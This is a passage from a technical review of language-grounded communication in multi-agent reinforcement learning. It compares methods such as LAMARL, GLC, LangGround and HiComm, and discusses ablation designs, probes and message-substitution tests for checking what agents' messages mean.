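*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents LAMARL, a method that gives agents words to send. A designer writes a set of rules, called the oracle, that turns any observation into a short description. The vocabulary for Predator-Prey is Prey, North, South, East, West and Center. If an agent sees a prey in the lower right part of the grid, the oracle outputs "Prey South East".

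A captioning loss trains the sender to produce the oracle's words w₁, w₂, … from its observation o:

captioning loss = −Σₖ log p(wₖ | o, w₁, …, wₖ₋₁).

If the sender gives the three words of "Prey South East" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.69 = 1.02 nats. Most of it comes from the uncertainty about "East".

A contrastive loss trains the network that receivers use to read messages. For every pairing of a joint observation oⱼ (what the whole team sees) with a set of descriptions lₖ in a batch, the loss is

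−cos(V(oⱼ), L(lₖ)) if j = k, and +cos(V(oⱼ), L(lₖ)) if j ≠ k.

V encodes observations from the whole team, and L encodes sentences. Receivers therefore learn to connect words with things they cannot see themselves, but using the whole team's observations requires centralised training.

The gradients of these losses also update the encoders that process observations for the policy and the critic. LAMARL divides each loss by its most recent value, so all of them keep roughly equal influence. As the captioning loss shrinks, its weight grows, so the agents are still trained to describe the world.

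The LAMARL researchers compared methods on five tasks, with seven runs each. Two are predator-prey games, one on a grid and one in continuous space. In a foraging game, collecting a resource takes one, two or three agents, depending on its colour. In a placement game, two agents must find two landmarks of the same colour and stand on them. In a reference game, each agent must reach a landmark that only its partner can identify.

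The baselines were agents that sent no messages and agents that sent one of three kinds of real-valued message: two numbers trained through the channel, two numbers with an autoencoding loss, or four numbers trained to match the embedding of a description, as in LangGround. LAMARL reached the best final performance in all five tasks and learned fastest in three. Agents with LangGround-style messages usually came second, but in the placement game they did no better than agents without messages, and agents whose messages had no grounding loss nearly matched LAMARL.

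LAMARL's agents sent an average of only 1.19 words per message, so a wider channel cannot explain why they did better. But the oracle describes only what matters for the task, which gave them knowledge that the autoencoding agents lacked. In the room with four quadrants, such an oracle would report the goal and leave out the wall colour. The LangGround-style agents had the same descriptions but had to fit them into four numbers instead of the 256 that Li and colleagues used.

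### Gains without any messages

The ablation used Predator-Prey on an 18×18 grid, again with seven runs per version. The versions differed in what the agents sent and in whether they trained on the language losses.

| Language losses | Messages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The agents' own words | Best, level with the oracle's words |
| Yes | The oracle's words | Best, level with the agents' own words |
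| Yes | None | Better than silent agents without the losses |
| No | The oracle's words | Worse than the same messages with the losses |
| No | Raw observations | Worse than every version that sent words |
| No | None | Worse than silent agents with the losses |

The comparison between the two silent versions is the most informative. Neither received any messages, so the language losses must have helped by changing the agents' networks. Lin and colleagues' study of autoencoded messages lacked this control.

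The improvement could have come through the policy or through the critic. An observation in this task consists of the agent's position and the colours of 25 cells. To write "Prey South East", the agent has to detect the prey in those colours and combine this with its own position, and its policy can use the same features to move. The contrastive loss also trains the critic's encoder on all agents' observations. The critic is not used after training, but a better critic gives the policy a better learning signal. The ablation does not separate these two effects, or the effects of the two losses.

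The language losses also helped agents that received the oracle's words. This comparison is harder to interpret because the losses train both the network that reads the words and the one that processes observations. Agents without the losses had to learn what "North" meant from reward alone.

The messages themselves still helped, since agents that trained on the language and used it did better than those that trained on it but stayed silent. Their share of the benefit probably differs between tasks. In the reference game, only the partner can identify an agent's landmark, so better vision could not replace a message.

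Raw observations contain all the information in the oracle's words, but agents that received them did worse than agents that received the words, even when neither group trained on the language losses. Each observation has 77 numbers, so four agents together send 308. Guan and colleagues and Bae and colleagues also found that sharing everything hurt performance. The LAMARL paper attributes the difference to compression. However, the oracle also selects what is relevant, which compression does not necessarily do.

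It is unclear whether the benefit depended on language. The five location words combine into nine regions, so training the encoders with a plain region classifier might have worked just as well. A control with one arbitrary symbol per region would have helped test whether combining words added anything.

### New partners and planted messages

Agents from separate LAMARL runs learn the same language, so they should understand each other. To test this, the researchers formed teams of four agents drawn from one to four runs and played 25,000 episodes of Predator-Prey with each team. LAMARL had the highest success rate for every mixture, though its rate fell moderately as the teams became more mixed. Success rates fell clearly for agents using autoencoded messages or messages trained through the channel.

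Agents without messages declined only slightly. This suggests that incompatible ways of moving were not the main problem, although agents that communicate may also coordinate their movements more closely.

The LangGround-style messages declined about as much as those with no grounding loss, so training messages to match the embeddings of descriptions was not enough to give separate runs a common code. This may be partly because the targets differed between runs. If each run pre-trained its own language encoder, the same sentence would have had a different embedding in each.

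The researchers present a further experiment as a test of interaction with humans, though it had no human participants. They put agents from one trained team in an empty grid and inserted messages indicating a prey to the north, south, east or west. The agents became more likely to move in the indicated direction, though the effect was less clear for some messages, such as "Prey West".

That exception may come partly from the measure, which is

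p(action | message) / p(action | no message) − 1.

A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as +1, but a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 counts as only +0.17. These agents already tended to move left without a message, so their largest possible relative increase was smaller.

Like Eccles and colleagues' test with a chosen symbol, this is good evidence of positive listening, but it does not show whether "Prey North" works as a description or as a command to go up. An agent already at the top of the grid should search sideways if it treats the message as a description, but keep pushing upwards if it treats it as a command.

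### Discrete symbols with a translator

Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, combine language grounding with discrete messages. In their method, GLC, an autoencoder compresses each observation into symbols that take 32 bits. A translation network maps these symbols to a vector of 256 numbers. The total loss is

policy loss + λ_A × alignment + λ_R × reconstruction + λ_C × contrast.

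The alignment loss pulls the translated vector towards the embedding of a GPT-4 sentence, as in LangGround. The contrastive term applies Lo and colleagues' loss to the translated vectors, but counts only other agents' messages as positives. The weight on reconstruction grows during training, so agents first explore a code and then face more pressure to compress it.

Du and colleagues used the same two tasks as Li and colleagues, also with three seeds. The table gives the average number of steps to finish.

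| Messages | Bits per step | Predator-Prey, one cell of vision | Predator-Prey, own cell only | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 38.3 |
| Learned from reward | 8,192 | 5.5 | 15.0 | 20.4 |
| Autoencoded | 24 | 5.4 | 10.6 | 19.4 |
| LangGround | 8,192 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 19.1 |
| GLC | 32 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 14.9 |

GLC did best in every setting. LangGround and autoencoded messages were nearly tied, including in search and rescue, where Li and colleagues had found an advantage for LangGround. But autoencoded messages did better than LangGround on larger grids. With eight agents on a 15×15 grid, the success rates were 79% for GLC, 68% for autoencoded messages and 58% for LangGround. With ten agents on a 20×20 grid, they were 72%, 58% and 40%. Du and colleagues give no error bars for the larger grids.

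The ablation used Predator-Prey with vision limited to the agent's own cell. The full method averaged 9.13 steps. The average rose to 10.87 without the language loss, 11.02 without the autoencoder and 11.26 without the contrastive loss, so the language loss contributed no more than the other parts. The ablation did not include silent agents trained with the language loss, so it does not show whether the gain came through the messages. The reported errors of about 0.05 steps also seem too small, since the full method took 8.71 steps in another experiment on the same task.

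### Whether a readable message is understood

Li et al. and Du et al. measure readability in the same two ways, without human readers. They compute the cosine similarity between a message's vector and the embedding of what GPT-4 wrote in the same situation. They also translate the message into the nearest sentence in the dataset and compute a BLEU score, which measures how much of the sentence's wording matches GPT-4's.

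| Method | Cosine similarity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| LangGround | 0.79 to 0.82 | 0.42 to 0.52 |
| GLC | 0.84 to 0.87 | 0.51 to 0.65 |

GLC's lead over LangGround is less certain than it looks. Du and colleagues probably took their LangGround scores from Li and colleagues' earlier paper, since the numbers are identical except that the two versions of Predator-Prey are swapped. Du and colleagues collected their own, smaller set of GPT-4 sentences, so the two methods may have been scored against different reference texts.

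Cosine similarity is also the training target of the alignment loss. The translation step returns the sentence nearest to the message vector, and that sentence is always good English, even if the vector is random, so a fluent translation is not evidence that the message has meaning.

A message can also have a high similarity score and still name the wrong location. Li and colleagues tested messages about four prey locations withheld from training. For a prey at (1, 1), the similarity was 0.81, but their example message translates as "Moving up to converge on prey location at (1,0) for capture". A receiver that relied on this message would go to the wrong place, although nearly all of the wording is appropriate. The examples for the other three locations name the right cell.

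Receivers may also respond to a part of the message that the translation leaves out. With a cosine of 0.81, about a third of a LangGround message's squared length lies at right angles to the sentence's embedding. Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on a vector's length. In the room with four quadrants, a sender could always point its message exactly along the embedding of "I can see a wall" and use a different length for each quadrant. The message would score a perfect 1 for readability, and a receiver that had learned the lengths would always find the goal. The reported results don't show that LangGround's agents do this, but they could learn to through the reward gradient. LangGround's receivers also get the average of the team's messages, and the average of two sentence embeddings may not correspond to any sentence.

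In GLC, receivers process the symbols with one network, and a separate network translates them into sentence space. The readability scores therefore show what can be decoded from the symbols, as a probe's accuracy does, but not how receivers use them. GLC without the language loss had a similarity of 0.06, but its translation network had never trained on sentences, so the low score does not show that its symbols were meaningless.

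A more direct test is to let the agents exchange sentences with a partner. Both groups paired two trained agents with a GPT-4 agent. The GPT-4 agent received the sentence nearest to each message, and the trained agents received embeddings of its replies. The table gives the average number of steps and the standard deviation over 24 episodes. GLC's figures are from Du and colleagues, and the others are from Li and colleagues.

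| Agents paired with GPT-4 | Predator-Prey, one cell of vision | Predator-Prey, own cell only | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 10.6 ± 5.7 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 32.4 ± 13.5 |
| Autoencoded | 10.3 ± 6.5 | 17.5 ± 4.6 | 20.3 ± 9.1 |
| LangGround | 8.5 ± 5.8 | 15.5 ± 4.8 | 23.2 ± 10.6 |
| GLC | 7.9 ± 5.0 | 14.2 ± 3.8 | 18.7 ± 7.3 |

Autoencoded messages have no connection to English, so they show how well a team does when its members cannot understand each other. LangGround did somewhat better than autoencoded messages in both versions of Predator-Prey and somewhat worse in search and rescue. None of the three differences is statistically significant at the 5% level, even if all 24 episodes count as independent. GLC significantly outperformed autoencoded messages only in Predator-Prey with vision limited to the agent's own cell. For this setting, Du and colleagues also report an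 average of 20.21 steps for agents without messages, although episodes end after 20.

LAMARL leaves less room for hidden content because agents exchange only words. Its planted messages test the receivers without a translation step, but the test covers only four messages in one team. Receivers can also still interpret a word differently from the oracle's rules.

### The cost of needing descriptions

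All three methods need descriptions only during training, but those descriptions largely determine what agents can later say. LAMARL's vocabularies have between 6 and 11 words, and a designer must know in advance which facts each task requires. If the nine regions of the 18×18 grid are equal in size, a receiver that hears "Prey North" still has 36 cells to search. Agents that match the oracle have therefore learned the language well, but the language may not be the best code for the task. The captioning loss would penalise a sender for adding a fact that the oracle leaves out, even one that would help the team.

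LangGround needs no hand-written vocabulary, but it depends on how many situations the GPT-4 dataset covers. On a 10×10 grid, Li and colleagues provided sentences for only some of the states and then measured messages in the states without sentences. As coverage fell from 100% to 75%, 50% and 25%, similarity fell from 0.775 to 0.667, 0.304 and 0.188, and teams performed worse.

The weight on the language loss has to balance readability against usefulness. Agents could not learn the task when Li and colleagues set the weight too high, and their messages did not match the sentences when it was too low.

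GPT-4's sentences can also be wrong. In the search-and-rescue task, for example, a GPT-4 agent in Room 3 tells its teammates that it is moving to Room 5 to help with a bomb, but no hallway connects the two rooms and the environment rejects the move. If such a message stays in the dataset, the alignment loss trains agents to repeat a false report. Even a true sentence can be a poor target, because GPT-4 agents remember earlier messages and may write about a teammate's request, while the lookup uses only the current observation and action. Another agent that takes the same action in the same room might then learn to mention a request that nobody has made.

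## Where the improvement in teamwork comes from

Teams with grounded messages usually coordinate better than the comparison teams. The table gives one result for each main experiment. Its last column shows whether the researchers changed a trained team's messages to see how the receivers' behaviour changed.

| Experiment | What the loss targets | Who supplies the target | Task gain | Seeds | Use of messages tested |
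|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eccles and colleagues | Messages that depend on the sender's history, receivers that respond | The agents' own policies | Treasure Hunt reward: 12.45 without the losses, 15.14 with them | 50 | Yes, in two runs |
| Lin and colleagues | The sender's image features | The sender | RedBlueDoors reward: 0.123 without a channel, 0.984 with autoencoded messages | 10 | No |
| Wang and colleagues | The next image's latent | Images recorded beforehand | Clear corridor chosen: 0.496 without a report, 0.997 with one | 5 | Yes |
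| Lo and colleagues: CACL | Messages sent at about the same time | The whole team | Both prey caught: 48.33% without a channel, 66.67% with CACL | 6 | No |
| Guan and colleagues: MASIA | The global state and later summaries | The simulator and the encoder | StarCraft win rate: 29 points above no messages | 5 | No |
| Sun and colleagues: M2I2 | The global state and the team's actions | The simulator | Same StarCraft tasks: 36 points above no messages | 5 | No |
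| Bae and colleagues: LMAC | The global state | The simulator | Protoss win rate: 48.44% without messages, 57.96% with them | 5 | Only by training receivers on other messages |
| Yoshida and Taniguchi: MARL-CPC | Each agent's own observation | Each agent | Observer reward: 1.74 without messages, 7.31 with them | 10 | Yes |
| Takayama and colleagues: Dreamer-CPC | Each agent's observations and rewards | Each agent | CatchApple reward: 5.93 without messages, 28.53 with them | 10 | No |
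| Huang and colleagues: BEPAL | Every agent's motion and reward | The whole team | Attacks that scored: 8.35% without the loss, 83.64% with it | 5 | No |
| Li and colleagues: LangGround | GPT-4's sentences | A language model | Search and rescue: 38.3 steps without messages, 19.1 with them | 3 | Only with GPT-4 as a partner |
| LAMARL | Short descriptions of observations | A designer's rules | Best final performance in all five tasks | 7 | Yes, with four planted messages |

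(Sun and colleagues measured the gain for MASIA, Takayama and colleagues the one for MARL-CPC, and Du and colleagues the one for LangGround.)

In Treasure Hunt and football, the baseline teams had a communication channel and lacked only the auxiliary loss. Most of the other baselines lacked both, so the gain over them could come from the messages or from the loss's effect on the agents' own networks. Yarats and colleagues found that image reconstruction helped single agents in the second way.

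### Separating the loss from the channel

Researchers need four versions of the same team to separate these explanations, one for each combination of auxiliary loss on or off and channel open or closed. When the channel is closed, senders should still produce messages and train on any loss, but receivers should get scrambled symbols, as in Lowe and colleagues' control.

The success rates below are made up. They describe two imaginary methods, X and Y.

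| Method | Neither | Channel only | Loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 30% | 25% | 90% |
| Y | 20% | 30% | 80% | 90% |

A paper that left out the "loss only" column would report identical results for X and Y. The interaction tells them apart:

interaction = (both − loss only) − (channel only − neither).

For method X, opening the channel adds 65 points with the loss and 10 without it. The difference of 55 points is the interaction, the part of the gain that requires both the loss and the channel. For method Y, opening the channel adds 10 points with or without the loss, so the interaction is 0. Y's loss mostly improves how well agents perform without messages.

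The interaction can be large even when messages barely help. In Guan and colleagues' Traffic Junction results, agents scored 87.9% without messages, 15.8% when they shared all observations without the encoder, and 88.6% with MASIA. If silent agents trained with MASIA's losses also scored 87.9%, the interaction would be 72.8 points, although messages would improve on silence by only 0.7 points. Nearly all of the interaction would come from reversing the drop in score caused by sharing observations without the encoder. Researchers should therefore also report the difference in score between "both" and "loss only".

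The interaction is also harder to measure precisely. If each average has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the interaction has a standard error of 4 points. Matching the precision of a simple difference takes twice as many training runs per version. Success rates near 100% also leave little room for messages to improve performance.

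### Which versions the experiments included

| Experiment | Neither | Channel only | Loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eccles, Lin, Guan and Li with their colleagues; Yoshida and Taniguchi | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bae and colleagues | Yes | All observations shared | No | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Takayama and colleagues | Yes | No | World model without messages | Yes |
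| Lo and colleagues | Yes | With DIAL's gradients | Same as "neither" | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Raw images | Same as "neither" | Yes |
| LAMARL | Yes | The oracle's words or raw observations | Yes | Yes |

LAMARL comes closest to the full design, which would test language training and the communication channel separately and together. Training on the language helped even silent agents. However, the "channel only" agents did not write their own messages, so the ablation does not cleanly measure how language training and the channel interact.

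Neither Lo and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues needed a separate "loss only" version, because their losses could not affect the receivers with the channel closed. The gains they reported over silent teams must therefore come through the channel, apart from chance differences between runs.

Lin and colleagues measured positive listening by the reward gained from adding a channel, which was 0.807 in RedBlueDoors and 0.266 in the CIFAR game. But their silent agents also lacked the reconstruction loss, so these figures compare agents that had both the channel and the loss with agents that had neither. In the CIFAR game, agents without messages can only guess, so agents with the loss but no channel would score about 0.1. The channel's benefit with the loss, minus its benefit without the loss, is then (0.348 − 0.1) − (0.099 − 0.082), or about 0.23. This interaction is nearly the whole gain.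 The missing score can't be estimated this way in RedBlueDoors, because one agent could open both doors.

An experiment without messages suggests that "loss only" can score below "neither". Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, put four agents in a Minecraft-like world with 22 achievements, such as collecting coal or making a pickaxe. Each agent earned its own reward. An auxiliary loss trained the agents to predict facts about the other players, such as their positions and inventories. When all four learned from scratch, agents with the loss did worse than agents without it on almost all of the achievements.

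The prediction network seemed to work. In the examples that Ye and colleagues visualised, it roughly predicted where another player would move. They suggest that the loss did not help because agents were seldom within sight of each other. A new agent trained alongside experts averaged 15.44 achievements with the loss and 14.44 without it, a difference within the reported error. An agent that could not see the experts also averaged 15.44.

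This negative result concerns predictions about other players, so it is not evidence against grounding messages. But if an auxiliary loss harms agents' own play, comparing agents that have both the loss and messages with agents that have neither understates what the messages contribute.

The agents in this world also helped each other without communicating. When an agent used a crafting table, another agent had built it more than 90% of the time. This would happen 75% of the time if agents chose at random among the four agents' tables.

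### Whether the tasks need communication

Messages can improve teamwork only if agents lack something that a teammate could tell them. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined the related question of whether popular benchmarks require agents to remember the past and coordinate using private information. They trained standard agents on 37 scenarios with ten seeds each, and compared agents with recurrent memory to reactive agents, which act only on the current observation.

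Their measures use conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y when Z is already known. Below, O is an agent's current observation, A is its action and H is its history. The subscripts i and j stand for two agents.

- The memory–reactive gap is the reward of agents with memory minus that of reactive agents.
- History–action relevance, I(Hⱼ; Aⱼ | Oⱼ), measures how much an agent's action depends on its past.
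- Observation–action relevance, I(Oⱼ; Aⱼ), measures how well the current observation predicts the action.
- Private information flow, I(Hᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | Hⱼ, Oⱼ), measures whether what agent i knows helps predict agent j's action, beyond what j knows.
- Action–action coupling, I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ), measures whether simultaneous actions go together beyond what current observations explain.
- Directed action information is the average over an episode of I(Hᵢ; Aⱼ | Hⱼ). It measures whether i's past helps predict j's next action.

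Tessera and colleagues count memory as useful if the gap is statistically significant and history–action relevance is above a baseline. They get this baseline by shuffling each agent's actions within an episode, which breaks the links between actions and everything else. The other columns in the table give the number of scenarios where that column's measure exceeded its shuffled baseline.

| Benchmark | Memory helps | Private information flow | Simultaneous coordination | Coordination over time |
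|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (moving particles) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX V1 (StarCraft-like battles) | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX V2 (randomised battles) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax (robot control) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi (a card game) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 (a shared kitchen) | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
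| Overcooked V2 (with hidden information) | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

Memory brought a significant gain in only 16 of the 37 scenarios. Reactive agents did about as well as agents with memory in Hanabi, in every Overcooked layout and in four of the five MaBrax scenarios. Yet history–action relevance exceeded its baseline in all 37, so agents often relied on history without gaining from it. In Hanabi, the gap may be small because the training algorithms failed to exploit memory rather than because the task is easy.

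Agents may need messages even in a task they can solve without memory. In the room with four quadrants, the receiver needs the message giving the goal's location, but it doesn't have to remember the location if it receives that message at every step. Memory helps agents in the StarCraft-like battles, but this does not prove that communication helps them too.

Private information flow is a poor test of whether agents use messages, because it discounts everything in the receiver's observation, including the messages it gets. If each agent chooses its action from its own history and observation, with independent randomness, the true value is always 0. Positive estimates must then come from imperfect estimation, for example when the estimator fails to account fully for what agent j knows. Shuffling does not rule out such errors, because it also breaks the link between an agent's actions and its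 own observations. The rise from 1 of 5 scenarios in Overcooked V1 to 9 of 11 in V2 suggests that the estimates track hidden information in some way, but they do not show that the information reached a teammate.

Directed action information can detect the effect of a new message because it does not control for the receiver's current observation. Normalised to a scale from 0 to 1, it was highest in Speaker–Listener, at over 0.15. In this MPE task, a stationary sender sees the goal and the receiver must move there. But it was also about 0.12 in Simple Spread, where agents have no channel and coordinate by watching each other move. Tessera and colleagues call a positive value genuine causal influence in one place, but elsewhere note that their measures capture statistical dependence rather than causes.

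Training silent agents is a more direct way to find out whether a task needs communication. In Guan and colleagues' comparison on recorded expert episodes, silent agents succeeded in 0.25% of Hallway episodes, while agents using MASIA succeeded in all of them. In a foraging game, where agents can see the food near them, silent agents scored 82.9 and agents using MASIA scored 88.7, with reported spreads of about 13 points. Silent agents also did well in Traffic Junction. In the Terran battles of SMACv2, even giving agents the true global state hardly helped.

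Large gains are therefore most convincing as evidence of communication in tasks like Hallway and the CIFAR game, where the receiver can get the missing fact only from the messages. A small gain in foraging or Traffic Junction is weak evidence about the quality of the messages.

### Whether reward should shape the messages

Lin and colleagues and Lo and colleagues both found that adding reward-based training to their self-supervised messages usually hurt performance and never clearly helped. In *HiComm*, by contrast, Zhao, Jha and colleagues (2026) found that performance fell when they stopped the reward gradient from reaching the parts of the system that handle communication.

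In HiComm, a receiver requests information by turning its observation into a query, which it uses to choose a topic and then a sender. The sender picks the entry under that topic that best matches the query and returns it unchanged. For example, if the topic is a section of a computer network, the reply might be the sender's five numbers about one machine. The messages are grounded by design, so the agents only have to learn what to request and from whom.

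The reward gradient and an auxiliary loss train these choices. The gradient passes through them to the communication modules. The loss favours entries where the sender's numbers are higher than the receiver's, as a rough measure of what the receiver would learn.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method in a simulated attack on a computer network with nine sections of 16 machines. Six attacking agents shared a reward and faced a fixed defending team. The table gives average rewards for two training algorithms, one in which each agent has its own critic and one in which a central critic uses information from the whole team.

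| Version | Independent critics | Central critic |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1,527 | 1,941 |
| No messages | 1,436 | 990 |
| No reward gradient to any communication module | 1,331 | 864 |
| No reward gradient to the choice of sender | 1,481 | 1,645 |
| No reward gradient to the choice of topic and entry | 1,307 | 1,083 |
| No reward gradient to the query | 1,422 | 618 |
| Autoencoded messages broadcast to everyone | 1,603 | 1,543 |

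Without the reward gradient, agents with messages did worse than agents without them under both algorithms. But Zhao and colleagues explain that the auxiliary loss does not train the query network directly, so cutting that network's reward gradient leaves the query effectively random. Cutting the gradient only to the choice of sender, or only to the choice of topic and entry, is a fairer test of the training signal's source, because the auxiliary loss still trains those choices. Both versions did worse than the full method, and performance fell more when the gradient to the choice of topic and entry was cut.

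In the last row, messages helped without the reward gradient. Teams using autoencoded messages earned more reward than silent teams under both algorithms, and with independent critics they also earned more than teams using HiComm. However, those teams completed the final stage of an attack less often than silent teams, so their higher reward came from other actions. Zhao and colleagues report 100 test episodes per version but not the number of training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

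No experiment has established why reward gradients helped here and hurt in the two earlier studies. The following explanations are hypotheses.

The first possible explanation is joint training. Lin and colleagues' agents trained independently, and a message policy that learns from its own reward gets a noisy signal. HiComm trains its communication modules and policies together and passes gradients between agents. A central critic may make those gradients more reliable. Removing the gradients from all the modules lowered performance by 1,077 points with the central critic and by 196 with independent critics. But joint training cannot be the whole explanation, because Lo and colleagues also passed gradients between agents, and performance still fell.

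The type of channel may matter more. In the earlier studies, reward could change what a symbol or vector meant while the receivers were still learning to read it. In HiComm, reward changes which entry a receiver gets, but each entry's meaning stays fixed. Reward gradients may therefore help agents select facts but harm the way they encode them. Consistent with this, adding a small learned encoder to HiComm's replies cut the reward to 844 with independent critics and 1,544 with the central one.

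The source of the improvement may also depend on what the auxiliary loss can do alone. An autoencoder is trained to preserve everything the sender sees, so its messages may still contain what the receiver needs. HiComm sends one entry at a time, and its auxiliary loss favours new information whether or not it is relevant to the task, so only reward can lead it to select the relevant facts.

Researchers could test these hypotheses by training HiComm with raw entries and with learned codes, each with and without the reward gradient, and repeating all four versions with both kinds of critic. If the channel hypothesis is right, the gradient should help with raw entries and hurt with learned codes, whichever critic the agents use.

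## How to test that a message means what its designer intended

It takes more than one experiment to show that messages contain the intended fact, that receivers act on it, and that the team relies on nothing else in the messages.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe messages for the fact | The fact is readable from the messages | Whether receivers use it | New episodes, shuffled labels and a probe on the sender's inputs |
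| Substitute a message with another meaning | The receiver acts on the new meaning | Whether senders report the fact reliably | A substitute with the same meaning |
| Let an outsider decode the messages | One code fits both messages and actions | Whether another code fits equally well | Messages reassigned between episodes |
| Change the partner or the channel | Agents can communicate outside the pairing they trained in | What a code that fails this test means to its own team | Mixed teams without a channel |

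### Probes and the bits they imply

Lo and colleagues' probes may have predicted the goal's region partly by identifying the episode. Holding out whole episodes prevents this but requires many episodes. That study had 30 per method, so a 30% test set would contain only nine. If episodes contribute equally, getting the region wrong for one would lower accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how well it can score when the labels have no real link to the messages. Because the goal's region stays the same throughout an episode, researchers should swap labels between whole episodes, for example by giving every message from episode 3 the region from episode 17. With five balanced classes, chance is 20%, and a probe that still scores well above that must be recognising which episode each message came from. Shuffling the labels of individual messages would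 hide this problem, because recognising the episode would no longer help the probe predict the label.

A probe on the sender's inputs shows how much information about the goal the sender could report, since a message computed from those inputs cannot contain more than they do. If a probe predicts the region correctly from 91% of messages but only 50% of inputs, then either data leaked between the training and test sets, the probe works poorly on the inputs, or the researcher left out an input such as the sender's memory. Probing an untrained sender also helps, because Lowe and colleagues found that random weights can produce informative messages.

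Accuracies are hard to compare between probes with different numbers of classes. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts accuracy into a minimum number of bits. For K equally likely classes and a probe with error rate e,

I(M; X) ≥ log₂ K − h(e) − e log₂(K − 1),

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

The subtracted terms add up to the most uncertainty that can remain after the probe's guess. The first, h(e), is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. With probability e the guess is wrong, and the true class is then one of the K − 1 others, which adds at most log₂(K − 1) bits. The probe computes its guess from the message, so the message contains at least as much information about the class as the guess does. The table applies the bound to Lo and colleagues' probes for the goal's region.

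| Step, for five classes | CACL | Autoencoded |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.28% | 76.14% |
| Error rate e | 0.0872 | 0.2386 |
| h(e) | 0.427 bits | 0.793 bits |
| e × log₂ 4 | 0.174 bits | 0.477 bits |
| Most uncertainty that can remain | 0.601 bits | 1.270 bits |
| Least information, out of 2.32 bits | 1.72 bits | 1.05 bits |

These bounds assume the measured accuracies are reliable. If CACL's accuracy fell to 60% on new episodes, its bound would fall to 0.55 bits.

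The bounds also don't prove that CACL's messages contain more information about the region than autoencoded messages do, because the possible ranges overlap. The true value is between 1.72 and 2.32 bits for CACL and between 1.05 and 2.32 bits for autoencoding. The lower bounds assume that a probe's errors spread evenly over the other classes, which is when its guesses carry the least information. If the errors on autoencoded messages always fell on one neighbouring region, the guesses alone would carry 1.53 bits. Researchers can therefore allow a better estimate by publishing which classes their probe confuses.

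Even a sound probe cannot distinguish the goal from something that always accompanies it. If goals at the top left are always next to a red wall, a probe can recover the goal's position from a message about the wall. Moving the goal in the simulator while leaving the wall in place shows which one the sender reports.

### Replacing a message with one that means something else

To find out whether receivers use a fact, researchers have to change the messages. Suppose the goal is at the top right of the room with four quadrants, and the researcher replaces the sender's message with one from an episode in which the goal was at the bottom left. A receiver that uses messages as intended will go to the bottom left. Eccles and colleagues ran a test like this with one symbol in Treasure Hunt.

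The researcher should record where the receiver goes as well as whether it succeeds. When messages are replaced at random, a receiver that always follows them finds the goal 25% of the time, because a quarter of the replacements happen to name the right quadrant. A receiver that is completely confused by the replacements and guesses a quadrant would have the same success rate.

Messages from another moment or another agent are better replacements than zeros because they resemble the messages the receiver trained on, but the researcher still has to choose them carefully. A message from earlier in the same episode may contain the same goal, so the swap changes nothing. If a receiver with recurrent memory has already stored the original information, the replacements have to start earlier. A message from another agent may give a position relative to that agent, which would mislead the receiver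 for reasons unrelated to the goal.

The most useful control is to replace a message with one from another episode that has the same intended meaning. If messages convey only the goal, the receiver should behave as before. If its behaviour changes, either the receiver is using something else in the message or the replacement itself was disruptive.

Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Master-Mind*, tested several replacements on agents that must reach separate goals in a maze without colliding. Before every move, nearby agents exchange messages over four rounds. Each message combines learned features with an intent, a set of five numbers representing the sender's current preferences among five actions. In every round, an agent samples an action from its policy and shifts its intent towards that action. After the last round, it takes the action its intent favours.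 The agents learned by imitating expert solutions, and some then trained further on reward.

The researchers altered the messages of trained teams in 128 test cases per team size. Removing the learned features lowered the success rate only slightly, but removing the intent lowered it sharply in large teams. Agents that kept sending their random initial intent did about as badly as agents that sent none. Swapping whole sets of incoming messages between agents also lowered the success rate sharply. Further training on reward made teams more robust, but the pattern stayed the same.

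Receivers therefore relied on up-to-date intents from the right neighbours, although two details of the test may exaggerate the effect. First, an initial intent repeated in later rounds is an unusual message. With the published settings, initial values are typically around 1, but drawing the same action four times raises its value to about 10. An intent from another agent in the same round would be a more typical replacement. Second, an agent's incoming messages normally include its own. If the swap moved that message too, the agent also lost information it had passed to itself.

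None of these replacements tests whether an agent responds to a message in the intended way. A direct test would send an agent the message that its neighbour is about to enter a passage and check whether the agent waits. Vyaltsev and colleagues also point out that their tests show what the trained policies rely on, not how well a team would perform if it were retrained without part of the message.

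Messages about plans can carry information that the sender's inputs do not contain. In another experiment, two agents had to swap places in a narrow corridor. Either could go first, and their observations did not determine which one would. Agents that exchanged intents chose compatible actions 94.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for three methods that draw each agent's action separately. Random draws during the exchange settled who would go first, so a probe on the agents' observations could not have predicted the order.

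### When the wrong message also helps

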